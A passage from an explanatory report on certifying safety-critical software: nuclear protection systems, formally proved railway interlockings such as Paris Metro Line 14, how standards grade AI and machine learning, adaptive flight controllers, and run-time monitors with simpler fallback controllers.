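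ONR describes computer-based safety systems as "inherently complex and not amenable to traditional methods of reliability assessment". Engineers can use those methods to analyse a hard-wired circuit that compares a voltage with a limit, but hard-wired electronics can do much less than software. When ONR assessed a later reactor design, it reported significant shortfalls in how developers had produced FirmSys, a platform meant for the most critical class of system. It also reported a programme of work to correct them, and found that the design's hardware-based secondary protection system provided adequate diversity.

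### Is diversity worth the trouble?

The nuclear industry objects that a second system brings its own complexity and delays upgrades that would make plants safer. Both complaints have some merit. NEI points out that a digital system can check itself continuously and report a fault at once, which its analogue predecessor could not do. Plants keep the old equipment for as long as the argument about a back-up continues. The task force says that "costly delays" have marred several nuclear software projects, although it blames poor coordination between development and approval, not diversity.

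Diversity inside the software adds complexity. Ashmore and colleagues describe a naval command system of about 8,000 lines that checked each result and switched to an alternative piece of code if the check failed. This dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%, but it made the program larger and slower. The task force warns that a mechanism for tolerating faults can itself cause failures. IEC 60880 also has a section on balancing the drawbacks of diversity against its benefits.

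The regulators' answer is to keep the second system simple. A hard-wired trip on high pressure adds equipment to the plant but no code to the main computer, and engineers can test it separately. This seems to answer the complaint about complexity better than the complaint about delay, because engineers still have to design, install and maintain the extra equipment.

In the United States the argument has centred on Branch Technical Position 7-19, the guidance that NRC staff use to review defences against common-cause failure. An applicant analyses whether other equipment would keep the plant safe if a shared fault disabled the digital system. According to NEI, Revision 8 lets an applicant instead rule out such a fault through diversity within the system, testing, or defensive measures in the design.

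NEI's draft develops the third option. It sets objectives for software development, based mainly on the industrial standard IEC 61508, and the applicant would have to show in an assurance case that the software meets them. If the argument succeeds, the parts it covers would no longer count as possible sources of common-cause failure, but the applicant would still have to analyse others, such as data communications.

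As evidence, NEI cites a review by EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, of digital platforms developed to the standard's third level. The platforms had run for more than 1.6 billion hours without any sign of a common-cause software failure. If those hours were a fair test, they would support a rate of fewer than about two such failures per billion hours, with 95% confidence.

These operating hours are probably not a fair test of a reactor trip. They come from many installations, most of which presumably spent them in normal operation, while protection software matters in emergencies that hardly ever happen. The review covered the platforms, but NEI extends its conclusion to the application software that engineers write for each plant. The task force gives credit for operating experience only if the functions and the pattern of inputs can be shown to be the same. The A330's 8.7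 million uneventful flights are another reason for caution. The record is good evidence that careful development makes such failures rare, but not that a plant can do without a back-up.

The US National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) listed common-cause software failure among its main technical issues but found "no insurmountable barriers" to digital systems. In 2023 the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved closer to the industry's position by agreeing that an applicant could use a risk analysis to show that a plant has enough protection, even without a diverse automatic back-up. The staff revised the technical position in 2024. The change makes the policy more flexible, but such an analysis needs a figure for how often the software will fail. Unless the applicant makes a worst-case assumption, that figure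 will be as hard to justify as it was at Sizewell B.

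## Fail-safe states and mathematical proof in railway signalling

A railway signalling system, like a reactor protection system, nearly always has a safe action available, because it can stop the trains. Engineers can therefore state in a few lines of logic what the software must never do, and then try to prove that it never does. Since 1998, Paris has run a driverless metro line on software proved this way.

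### Interlocking and the safe stopped state

An interlocking is the system that controls signals and points, the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another. It sets routes, each running from one signal to the next. Two routes conflict if trains cannot safely use both at once, for example because the routes cross. Before the interlocking turns a signal green, it checks that no conflicting route is set, that the points are in the right position, and that the track ahead is clear. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen Metro's interlocking is at SIL 4, the strictest level, while control of the train doors is at SIL 3.

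Signalling equipment is fail-safe, meaning that signals turn red when something goes wrong. A track circuit, the traditional way to detect trains, passes a small current through the rails to hold a relay closed. A train's wheels short-circuit the rails, so the relay opens and the interlocking treats the track as occupied. A power cut or a broken wire also opens the relay and so stops trains.

Computers can follow the same principle. EN 50716, the European railway software standard (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2023), describes how to combine the outputs of several versions of a program. If the system has a safe state, the standard suggests sending a fail-safe output unless all versions agree. Two versions are usually enough for this. If there is no safe state, it suggests majority voting or, when no majority exists, methods such as taking the middle value.

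Suppose a signalling system compares the outputs of two computers and stops the trains when they differ. If each computer has a one in 10,000 chance of a hardware error in a given hour, and the errors are independent, the system will stop the trains about once in 5,000 hours, but both computers will be wrong together at most once in 100 million hours. An aircraft cannot stop in flight when two flight control computers disagree, so designers add at least a third to determine which is right. But comparing identical programs does not reveal a fault they share, so engineers still need strong evidence that the program is correct.

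Having a safe stopped state also means that engineers have less to prove. An interlocking that kept every signal red would stop all traffic, but it would never cause a collision. Engineers can therefore prove that dangerous events never happen and use ordinary tests to check that trains keep moving. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) reports checking 137 properties of a realistic interlocking, but defers a harder one, that every train entering a route eventually leaves it, to later work. Flight software is different because sending no command can be as dangerous as sending the wrong one.

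Stopping a train is not perfectly safe. Passengers may be stuck in a tunnel, and staff may have to authorise drivers to pass red signals without the interlocking's full protection. A system that stops trains too often can therefore create new risks.

### Searching every state of a small junction

Suppose two lines merge at a set of points and lead to one platform. Route 1 starts at signal 1 and needs the points in their normal position. Route 2 starts at signal 2 and needs them reversed. Each route can be free, reserved with its signal red, or reserved with its signal green. The points have two positions, and the platform track is either clear or occupied. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations.

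The interlocking follows these rules:

- It reserves a route only if both routes are free and the platform track is clear.
- It then moves the points to the position that the route needs.
- It turns the signal green once the points are in position, provided the track is still clear.
- When the train passes the signal, the signal turns red. When the train leaves the platform, the route becomes free.

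The safety property is that the two signals are never green together:

not (signal 1 is green and signal 2 is green)

A model checker is a program that starts from the initial state, tries every event that could happen next, and repeats this for each new state it finds. Starting with both routes free and the points normal, it finds that only 10 of the 36 combinations can occur. None of the 10 has both signals green, so the property holds.

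If a programmer forgets to check that the other route is free, the model checker finds a sequence of five events that leads to danger: the interlocking reserves route 1, turns signal 1 green, reserves route 2, moves the points and turns signal 2 green. A tester might never think to request route 2 after signal 1 turns green.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of routes. If each route has three possible states, 100 routes have 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, before counting points and trains. Many cannot occur, but the rest can still be far too many to search. *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) describes a model checker that could handle a small Belgian station but not larger ones, so the paper divides a medium-sized station into parts and verifies properties of each. *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) instead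 simulates the scenarios most likely to happen in practice. This is faster but can miss a rare dangerous state, so it is not a proof.

A prover can avoid listing states. In the example, at most one route is reserved at the start. Only the first rule reserves a route, and it applies only when both are free. Two routes are therefore never reserved together, however long the system runs, so the signals are never both green. Similar reasoning works for a station with hundreds of routes. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes SafeCap, a tool that proves such properties automatically and reports errors in the notation that signalling engineers use. At that time it only supplemented manual checks and tests, but its developers were preparing a safety case for replacing some of them.

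### The B method

SafeCap checks an interlocking after engineers have designed it. With the B method, which dates from the late 1980s, they prove the program as they write it. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) describes the method's stages as a specification, a series of refinements and then code generation.

Engineers first write an abstract specification of what the program must do, without deciding how. For an interlocking, they could define a set of reserved routes and require that no two routes in the set ever conflict. A "reserve" operation would add a route to the set, provided the route conflicts with none already there.

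A tool then generates proof obligations, which are the statements that must be true for the specification to be consistent. One is that the requirement holds at the start, which is obvious here because L is empty. Another is that "reserve" preserves it:

If no two routes in L conflict, and r conflicts with no route in L, then no two routes in L ∪ {r} conflict.

Next, the engineers refine the specification by making it more concrete. They might replace the set with a table with one true-or-false entry for each route, and state that an entry is true exactly when its route is in L. The tool generates new obligations to show that the table version never does anything the set version does not allow. A large program may need several refinements.

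The last refinement uses only constructs found in ordinary programming languages. Leuschel (2024), in *Programming in B*, explains that this lower-level form has no sets and no statements about "all" or "some" items. A translator then converts it into a language such as Ada. If all the proofs are correct, and the translator and compiler introduce no errors, the program meets the abstract specification for every input.

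*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe et al., 2020) gives figures for a typical automatic train pilot, whose main job is to apply the emergency brake if the train goes too fast. The tool generated 23,000 proof obligations and proved 83% of them automatically. Engineers had to guide it through the other 17%, about 3,900. They also added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover, and proved about 450 of these by hand. Checking the rules is essential because a single false one could make the tool accept an invalid proof. The project also included 110,000 lines of handwritten code, not developed in B, for functions that were not safety-critical.

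Larger programs are possible. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a controller with 160,000 proof obligations and 300,000 lines of generated Ada, and notes that the proofs account for a substantial part of development costs.

### Paris Metro Line 14

Line 14, originally called Météor, opened in October 1998 as the first major use of the B method. Lecomte and colleagues report that its safety-critical software consisted of over 110,000 lines of B, which a translator converted into 86,000 lines of Ada. Sources often give the number of proofs as about 27,800.

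The developers dropped unit tests, which check each module separately, because they had already proved that the modules met their specifications. They still tested the software's functions, its integration with the rest of the system and its operation on the line. According to Lecomte and colleagues, these tests found no bugs in the proved software, and nobody had found any in operation by 2020.

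This is an impressive record, though the four engineers who report it work for ClearSy, the company that makes the main B tool. It is also too short to establish a SIL 4 failure rate by itself. If the line is counted as one system running day and night, it ran for about 190,000 hours from 1998 to 2020. With no failures in that time, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but SIL 4 requires a rate below 10⁻⁸. The tests that followed the proof found no bugs, which is probably better evidence because large programs normally have many bugs at that stage.

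Suppliers have reused the approach widely. Siemens adapted the Line 14 product for other metros, including Line 4 in Paris, and Leuschel reports that around 100 lines use an Alstom product developed with B. Reuse spreads the cost of the proofs over many projects. Even so, Lecomte and colleagues say that industry adopts formal methods only if a standard or customer requires them, or if they make a task about ten times faster. The Paris transport operator RATP, the customer for Line 14, required them.

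### Errors in the hardware

A processor may execute a program wrongly even if the program has been proved correct. A memory cell may change its value, or a worn circuit may add two numbers incorrectly. French engineers addressed this in the 1980s with the coded processor, which Line 14 also uses. The coded processor adds redundant information to every number so that it can detect most errors.

Suppose the processor stores each number multiplied by 11, so 3 becomes 33 and 4 becomes 44. Their sum is 77, also a multiple of 11. A fault that flips one bit of the result changes it by a power of two, so the new value cannot be a multiple of 11.

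This check would not detect the processor adding the wrong variables, so each variable also has its own fixed remainder. If the first variable has a remainder of 2 and the second a remainder of 5, the stored values become 35 and 49. Their sum is 84, which leaves the expected remainder of 7 when divided by 11. If the processor adds the first variable to itself by mistake, it gets 70, which leaves a remainder of 4. Another term, which changes on every cycle, exposes results left over from earlier cycles.

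A separate fail-safe circuit checks the final code and, if the code is wrong, cuts off the output, which stops the train. In this example, a random error has about a one in 11 chance of passing the check, so real systems use a far larger number than 11. The coded processor lets one computer do work that would otherwise need two computers and a comparison of their results. But it cannot detect a mistake in the program's logic, because a processor that correctly executes the wrong program still produces valid codes.

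### Wrong assumptions and wrong track data

A proof is only as good as the description of the railway on which it relies. An automatic pilot calculates a braking curve from the track's geometry, including its slopes. Suppose a train travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. On level track it needs

20² / (2 × 1) = 200 metres

to stop. If the track actually slopes down by 2%, gravity reduces the braking to about 0.8 and the train needs 249 metres. If the data wrongly describes the track as level, a fully proved program will begin braking almost 50 metres too late.

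*Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) explains that the Line 14 engineers kept the software and the track data in one B project, an approach that becomes very difficult with large data sets. Engineers elsewhere used to check the data by hand, which usually took more than six months for 100,000 items and 1,000 rules. Software can now do this in minutes, once somebody has expressed the rules in logic. A typical rule is that an interlocking's list of signals must include every signal inside its territory.

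Engineers can use such rules to find contradictions and omissions in the data, but not to show that the data matches the real track, so they still have to survey the line and test the system on site. EN 50716 requires functional testing of the data at every level, and highly recommends formal proof of the data only at SIL 3 and 4.

Proving that a train's computer enforces every speed limit it receives does not protect against missing limits. In October 2017 a signalling computer on the Cambrian line in Wales restarted automatically and failed to load the temporary speed limits, although the signallers' screen showed them as loaded. The next morning a train that had not received a temporary 30 km/h limit approached a level crossing at 80 km/h. The limit was meant to give people using the crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt, and investigators learned of the problem because a driver reported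 a fault on his display.

### How the standards grade techniques

IEC 61508 and the railway standards grade techniques separately for each SIL. In EN 50716, a team must use any technique graded "mandatory". If it omits a "highly recommended" technique or uses one that is "not recommended", it must explain why in writing. The standard also lists approved combinations of techniques, which the assessor must accept if the team has applied them correctly. The assessor may also accept other combinations.

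These are some of the entries:

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding standard | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Language with defined, documented meaning | Recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Formal proof of components | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Running tests on components | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
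| Diverse programming | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

Basic Integrity is the lowest level, which the older standard EN 50128 called SIL 0 until CENELEC's *SIST EN 50128:2011/A2:2020* (2020) changed the name.

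Under these rules, proof can replace static analysis of a component at SIL 3 and 4, but it cannot replace testing. A team that wanted to drop unit tests today, as the Line 14 team did, would probably have to reach the required coverage by testing the integrated software. Diverse programming is optional in practice, because one approved combination of techniques for the software architecture uses error-detecting codes instead. In its template for IEC 61508, the British assessment scheme CASS (2023) tells assessors to look for a formal method in the software specification at SIL 4.

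EN 50716 replaced both EN 50128 and the separate standard for software on board trains, and it added guidance on models and iterative development. EN 50128 graded programming languages by name, whereas EN 50716 lists properties a language should have, such as strong type checking and support for static analysis, so a committee no longer has to add each new language to a table.

Its advice on dynamic objects, which a program creates while running, is less formal. An annex lists them with recursion, pointers and interrupts as features to avoid because they "make verification difficult". IEC 61508 grades its advice against them. According to the tool vendor Parasoft, the standard recommends avoiding dynamic objects at SIL 1 and highly recommends it from SIL 2 upwards. However, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a report on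 object-oriented software, points out that notes in the standard allow them if a team can address concerns such as memory allocation.

In dynamic reconfiguration, a system detects a failed part and reassigns its work to the parts that still function. This could keep trains running, but the assessor would have to consider every arrangement the system might adopt. Because trains can usually stop instead, railway engineers need this technique less than aircraft designers do.

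### What the entries on artificial intelligence mean

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 neither recommends nor discourages "artificial intelligence / fault correction" at SIL 1, and recommends against it at SIL 2 to 4. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the standard's reasons are that AI may make it harder to achieve correctness, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design. Yet *AI at work* (2021) notes that another part of the standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults.

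Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the entry concerns only AI that repairs or reorganises a control system after a fault. They say that if a trained model performs the system's main function, assessors could treat its errors as random failures and give them part of the permitted failure rate. The entry's wording supports their reading. But their proposal needs a reliable estimate of the model's error rate, and they concede that the 300 million failure-free hours SIL 4 would require are hard to accumulate.

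For railways, EN 50716 has closed this gap. EN 50128 mentioned AI only briefly, as *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) points out, and in connection with predicting and correcting faults. The new entry covers "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in general, and the standard explains it with four problems that it considers unsolved:

- The training data may omit situations that occur in practice.
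- Nobody can tell how much of the trained software the tests have covered, or supplement them with static analysis.
- It is hard to confirm that the model has learned the right function.
- Small changes to an input can completely change the result, because the model relies on correlations, not causes.

The claim about static analysis is too sweeping, since tools can analyse some small networks. The other three problems are harder to dismiss. "Not recommended" is not a ban, but a team that wanted to use machine learning would have to justify it despite these objections. The standard discourages the technique by name and also requires evidence that is very hard to produce, and that requirement would remain even if the entry were deleted.

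The exclusion has little effect on interlockings. EN 50716 says that machine learning is valuable where engineers cannot fully specify the requirements with truth tables and similar logic, and an interlocking's rules are easy to specify that way. The exclusion matters more for tasks such as recognising an obstacle on the track, for which nobody can write complete rules.

In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to its *Railway Applications* for comment. The draft adds no technical requirements and keeps the entry on AI, but clarifies that the entry covers software that runs in the railway system and does not directly apply to development tools. Engineers could therefore use a language model to draft code or test cases for an interlocking, as long as the result went through the usual verification. The distinction is sensible because reviewers and provers can check a short program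 however it was written.

IEC 61508 is also being revised, and the IEC lists 13 November 2026 as the date voting closes on the first part of the third edition. A 2025 draft published by BSI, the British standards body, divides AI software into classes. The standard would apply on its own to class I, while class II software would also have to meet additional requirements in a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

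## Adaptive flight controls and the monitors built around them

An aircraft that loses part of its tail has to keep flying, unlike a train, which can stop when its equipment fails. The aircraft may then behave quite unlike the one its computers were designed to control. An adaptive controller adjusts itself in flight to cope with such changes. Researchers have flown adaptive controllers since the 1960s, but certification depends on verifying a system's behaviour before it enters service, and an adaptive controller may behave differently afterwards.

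### How a controller adapts

An ordinary flight controller compares the aircraft's motion with what the pilot asked for and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The multiplier is called the gain. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, the controller overcorrects and the aircraft oscillates. The best gain depends on speed, altitude and weight.

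Most aircraft handle this by gain scheduling. Engineers work out sets of gains in advance for a range of flight conditions, and the computer looks up the set for the current condition. There are often as many as 30 sets, and each needs certification, according to Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International. Jacklin (2008) of NASA explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that engineers can test each set at the flight condition for which they chose it. But they cannot prepare a set for every way an aircraft might be damaged.

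An adaptive controller sets its own gains based on how the aircraft responds. An indirect controller first estimates how the aircraft has changed, such as how strongly it now responds to the elevators, and then calculates suitable gains. A direct controller adjusts the gains without this estimate until the aircraft's response matches that of a reference model, which calculates how the aircraft should respond.

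A very simple direct controller shows the principle. Let x be an unwanted pitch rate that would change at a rate of ax if nobody corrected it. The designer does not know a, which may be positive, in which case the aircraft is unstable. The controller applies a correction of −kx and adjusts its gain k by the rule

dk/dt = γx²

where t is time and γ is a positive constant that sets the speed of learning. The gain rises as long as there is an error and stops rising when the error disappears.

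### What a stability proof assumes

Engineers usually prove that such a controller is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy in a system with friction. It is positive everywhere except at the desired state, and it never increases. In this example, x changes at the rate (a − k)x, and a suitable function is

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2γ)

Differentiating V and substituting the two rates of change gives dV/dt = −x². V therefore falls as long as any error remains, and the error tends to zero whatever the value of a, so the designer doesn't need to know how unstable the aircraft is.

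However, the proof assumes that a is constant, that the controller measures x perfectly, and that its corrections act immediately. In flight, sensor noise prevents the measured x from staying at zero, and x² is never negative, so the gain k keeps rising after the aircraft has settled. If corrections arrive 0.1 seconds late and a is zero, the aircraft becomes unstable once k exceeds about 16. Reaching that value could take hours of smooth flight. In the NASA presentation *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, Nguyen (2018) explains that adaptive gains can grow without limit under small disturbances and that fast learning reduces the delay a controller can tolerate.

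Jacklin points out that the usual proofs also need a mathematical model of the aircraft, which damage can invalidate, and do not show how quickly the controller will learn. A controller that needs a minute to regain control is too slow if the aircraft will hit the ground in 20 seconds. Faster learning tends to cause oscillations, although a newer method, L1 adaptive control, is meant to separate the speed of learning from robustness.

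### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that one of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. The controller raised its gains until it detected signs of oscillation, then lowered them. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as good as the other two, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

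On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the aircraft's controls at 85,000 feet. The aircraft drifted off its heading, reached a peak of 266,000 feet while pointing 15° to the right, and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was then in an upside-down dive. The adaptive controller began to oscillate, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet, and the pilot died.

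Rushby attributes the crash to adaptive control, which is only partly fair. The electrical fault and the heading error came first, and the pilot had already lost control once before the controller started to oscillate. But the oscillation took away his last chance to recover.

Dydek and colleagues reproduced most of the sequence in a simulation by making one control surface suddenly lose 80% of its effectiveness. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight. They claim that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller, but their evidence is far too weak for that. They had no recorded flight data from the crash, so the 80% loss is only a possible explanation, and they report success against only that one failure, in a simulation.

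### NASA's F-15 flights

NASA later tested an adaptive controller, the Intelligent Flight Control System, on a heavily modified F-15 with small extra wings, or canards, near the front. The controller used simple neural networks, each essentially a weighted sum of its inputs. According to Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, it updated the weights 80 times a second by the rule

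dW/dt = −G(UB + L|U|W)

W is a weight, which acts like an extra gain. U is an error signal based on the difference between the aircraft's response and that of the reference model. B is the input that the weight multiplies, such as the angle of attack. G sets the speed of learning, and L sets the strength of the damping. The first term changes the weight to reduce the error, and the second pulls the weight back towards zero so that it cannot grow indefinitely.

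As further protection, the engineers put fixed limits on the weights and created "dead zones" so that the controller would not learn from small errors. To set the size of the dead zones, they simulated fairly aggressive manoeuvres in an undamaged aircraft and added 20% to the errors they saw.

In one series of flights, NASA made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards responded to the angle of attack. The table shows how far the gain could then fall before the aircraft became unstable. These values are converted from Bosworth's figures in decibels. The table also shows the phase margin, the extra lag the system could tolerate, in degrees of an oscillation's cycle.

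| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Tolerable fall in gain, without adaptation | With adaptation | Phase margin, without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

Adaptation helped most when the simulated damage was worst. But Bosworth had to hold the weights at their average values to calculate these stability margins, and the weights did not reliably settle in flight. When the pilot repeated one test at the −1.50 setting, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The overall gain kept rising, which could eventually have caused the controller to interact with vibrations of the airframe. The controller measured its errors but not its stability margin, so it could not detect this danger until oscillations began.

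In other flights, NASA froze the left half of the horizontal tail, so that a pitch command also rolled the aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports how two pilots rated the handling in formation flight, on a scale where lower numbers are better. The pilots coped well even without adaptation. One pilot's rating for precise flying improved from 5 to 3 on his second attempt, and the pilots had unconsciously learned to move the stick diagonally.

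Pitch control generally improved with adaptation, but one pilot rated roll control at 7 in two of his three tests because his corrections tended to make the aircraft oscillate. One weight caused most of the problem. Another could have corrected it but hardly changed, because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone meant to prevent harmful learning.

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report that adaptive controls showed promise in earlier flights for damage that makes an aircraft unstable, but had little or no benefit when a control surface failed. They then developed improved versions of the controls.

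Adaptive controllers have guided missiles and run industrial plants, but in January 2018 Nguyen reported that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace. Researchers have since mostly avoided the problem. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, NASA, 2024) focuses on networks that stop learning before they enter service, and regulators currently expect approved networks to stay frozen. Engineers can still retrain a frozen network with data from service, but they then replace it with another frozen one.

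### Which objectives become harder to meet

DO-178C does not prohibit adaptation. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA, attributes the difficulty of certifying adaptive systems to the assumption that developers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation.

Jacklin divided the earlier standard, DO-178B, into 25 topics and judged six to be harder for adaptive software, including the requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. He reports that some developers think existing methods can satisfy every guideline. He answers that a team can write the documents, but the standard gives no measure of whether they are adequate, and the FAA has no earlier approval to compare them with.

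Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA by Honeywell and NASA, went through the objectives in more detail, using an adaptive flight controller as the example. These are the main difficulties they found:

| What the team must show | Why adaptation makes it harder |
|---|---|
| The requirements describe all the software's behaviour | The behaviour depends on what the controller has learned |
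| Each test has a correct expected result | The same input can produce different outputs after different flights |
| The tests cover the requirements | The learned values have infinitely many combinations |
| The tests cover the program's structure | Structural coverage does not measure which learned values the tests have tried |
| The program has enough time and memory | The worst case must include everything the controller might learn |
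| The program does nothing unintended | Tracing the code does not reveal everything it may learn to do |

The structural coverage objective is almost meaningless for adaptive controllers. A program for the rule dk/dt = γx² needs no decisions, so a single test can execute every statement, and MC/DC requires no further tests. Yet that test tries only one starting gain. The F-15's pitch network had seven weights. Trying every combination of ten values per weight would take 10 million tests, or 116 days at one test per second, for each combination of speed, altitude and damage.

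Wilkinson and colleagues found that adaptive control probably made it no harder to follow coding standards or keep programs in separate partitions. They describe their example as deterministic, provided the tester knows the initial conditions and all the learned values. Rushby says that adaptive control departs from the guidelines because it is not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm. They disagree mostly about the word "deterministic". Testers can repeat a test exactly by restoring the learned values, but nobody can predict before approval which values the controller will have in a particular emergency.

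Wilkinson and colleagues recommend restricting every learned value to a known range and relying more on formal proof and simulation than on tests. They concede that nobody yet knows how to group learned values that produce equivalent behaviour, or how to count those that verification has covered. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, prefers an assurance case, an argument written for the particular system, because standards based on past experience adapt slowly to new technology. An assurance case would make the assumptions easier to see, but they would still need supporting evidence.

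Jacklin suggests two ways to make approval easier. One is to give the controller a narrower task. He cites a Garmin autopilot with a wing-leveling button that can recover an aircraft from 75° of roll and 50° of pitch. Its certification covers an aid the pilot chooses to use, not an adaptive controller that is always active. His other suggestion is to monitor the controller in flight.

### A monitor and a simple fallback

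A run-time monitor is a simple, verified component that watches a complex one and takes over when the complex one reaches a limit. In the Simplex architecture, designed by the computer scientist Lui Sha, an unverified controller flies the aircraft while the aircraft stays within a safe region. If the aircraft approaches the region's boundary, the monitor hands control to a simpler, certified controller. Rushby compares the boundary to a guardrail and suggests defining it with a Lyapunov function.

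ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance, is based on the same idea. ASTM International published it in 2017 for drones and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. Developers verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback to the level required for the hazard. The complex controller needs less evidence because safety no longer depends on it.

Rushby thinks this could work well for an undamaged aircraft. An adaptive controller could trim the aircraft more efficiently. The fallback would only have to be safe, so it could use far fewer sets of gains. That would make the certified part cheaper to develop than a conventional controller.

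Wilkinson and colleagues suggest blending the two controllers' commands during the handover to avoid a jolt. They also suggest using monitors to check the learned values, the controller's stability, its computing time, and the assumptions behind its proofs.

### When the monitor has to switch

Suppose engineers have shown that the fallback can recover the aircraft from any bank angle up to 60°. The monitor must switch early enough that the aircraft never banks more steeply than that. If it acts when the aircraft is rolling at p degrees per second, the aircraft will roll a further

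m = pd + bd²/2 + (p + bd)²/(2c)

degrees. Here d is the delay before the fallback takes effect, b is how quickly a faulty controller could speed up the roll during that delay, and c is how quickly the fallback can slow it down. The last term has the same form as the braking distance of a train.

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, and with b and c both 40° per second squared, the results are:

| Roll rate when the monitor acts | Further roll | Latest safe bank angle for switching |
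|---|---|---|
| 0° per second | 3.6° | 56.4° |
| 10° per second | 10.9° | 49.1° |
| 20° per second | 20.6° | 39.4° |
| 30° per second | 32.9° | 27.1° |

A monitor that measures both bank angle and roll rate can allow a steady turn at just under 56.4°. A simpler one that measures only bank angle must be set for the fastest roll it might encounter. If that is 20° per second, it must always switch at 39.4°.

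At 100 metres per second, the tightest level turn has a radius of about 590 metres at 60° of bank, 680 metres at 56.4° and 1,240 metres at 39.4°. The simpler monitor, which limits bank to 39.4°, more than doubles the radius possible at 60°. An airliner that seldom banks beyond 30° would lose nothing, but a drone that has to manoeuvre between obstacles might be unable to do its job. Reducing the delay to 0.1 seconds would raise the simpler monitor's limit to 50.6°, so faster equipment can recover much of the lost performance. A more detailed monitor also recovers some, but it needs more sensors and more verification.

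### Problems that a monitor does not solve

These figures depend on the fallback working as expected. Suppose damage to one wing halves the rate at which the fallback can slow the roll, and nothing else changes. A monitor that switches at 39.4° with the aircraft rolling at 20° per second would let it roll to about 73°. The engineers have not shown that the fallback can recover from there.

Rushby argues that it is almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage. Any part of any control surface might be missing, or broken and still flapping. Without such assumptions, nobody can define the safe region or show that the fallback will stay within it. He suggests removing the guardrail in a desperate emergency, but then the system or the pilot has to decide whether the emergency is real. He considers an automatic switch impossible to certify and thinks pilots would never use a manual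 one.

A monitor may also miss a problem that does not cross its limits. During the F-15's roll oscillations, the errors were too small to leave the controller's dead zone, so a monitor with a similar threshold would not have reacted. A lower threshold would make the monitor switch more often when nothing was wrong. If the monitor and the adaptive controller share a faulty sensor, both may be wrong at once.

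Supporters of adaptive control cite accidents in which conventional controls could not cope. Bosworth mentions an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings changed their sweep angle without the necessary transfer of fuel. Others point to a DC-10 that lost its hydraulics and crashed at Sioux City, and a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh after its rudder moved fully to one side. Rushby replies that a better aircraft would have been the preferable solution in the last two cases. The same could be said of the 1984 accident, because a simple interlock could stop the wings from moving until the fuel has moved. But the case for adaptation is strongest for failures that designers do not foresee, since they cannot design the aircraft to prevent them.

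The certification rules give little credit for that benefit. In a hypothetical example, damage beyond the ability of a conventional controller occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and an adaptive controller would save half of those aircraft, or five every 100 million hours. If its emergency switch also destroyed one healthy aircraft in the same period, the controller would still save five aircraft for each one it lost. However, the switch would fail certification, because its rate of catastrophic failure would be ten times the usual limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

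## What the restrictions cost and what safety they bought

The comparison of aircraft saved and lost through adaptive control used invented numbers because real ones are scarce. Companies rarely publish what they spend on critical software, and many estimates come from firms that sell tools or advice.

Certification has four main drawbacks: it requires spending money on evidence, causes delay, makes designers give up capability, and discourages changes to software that an authority has already approved.

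### The price of aircraft software at each level

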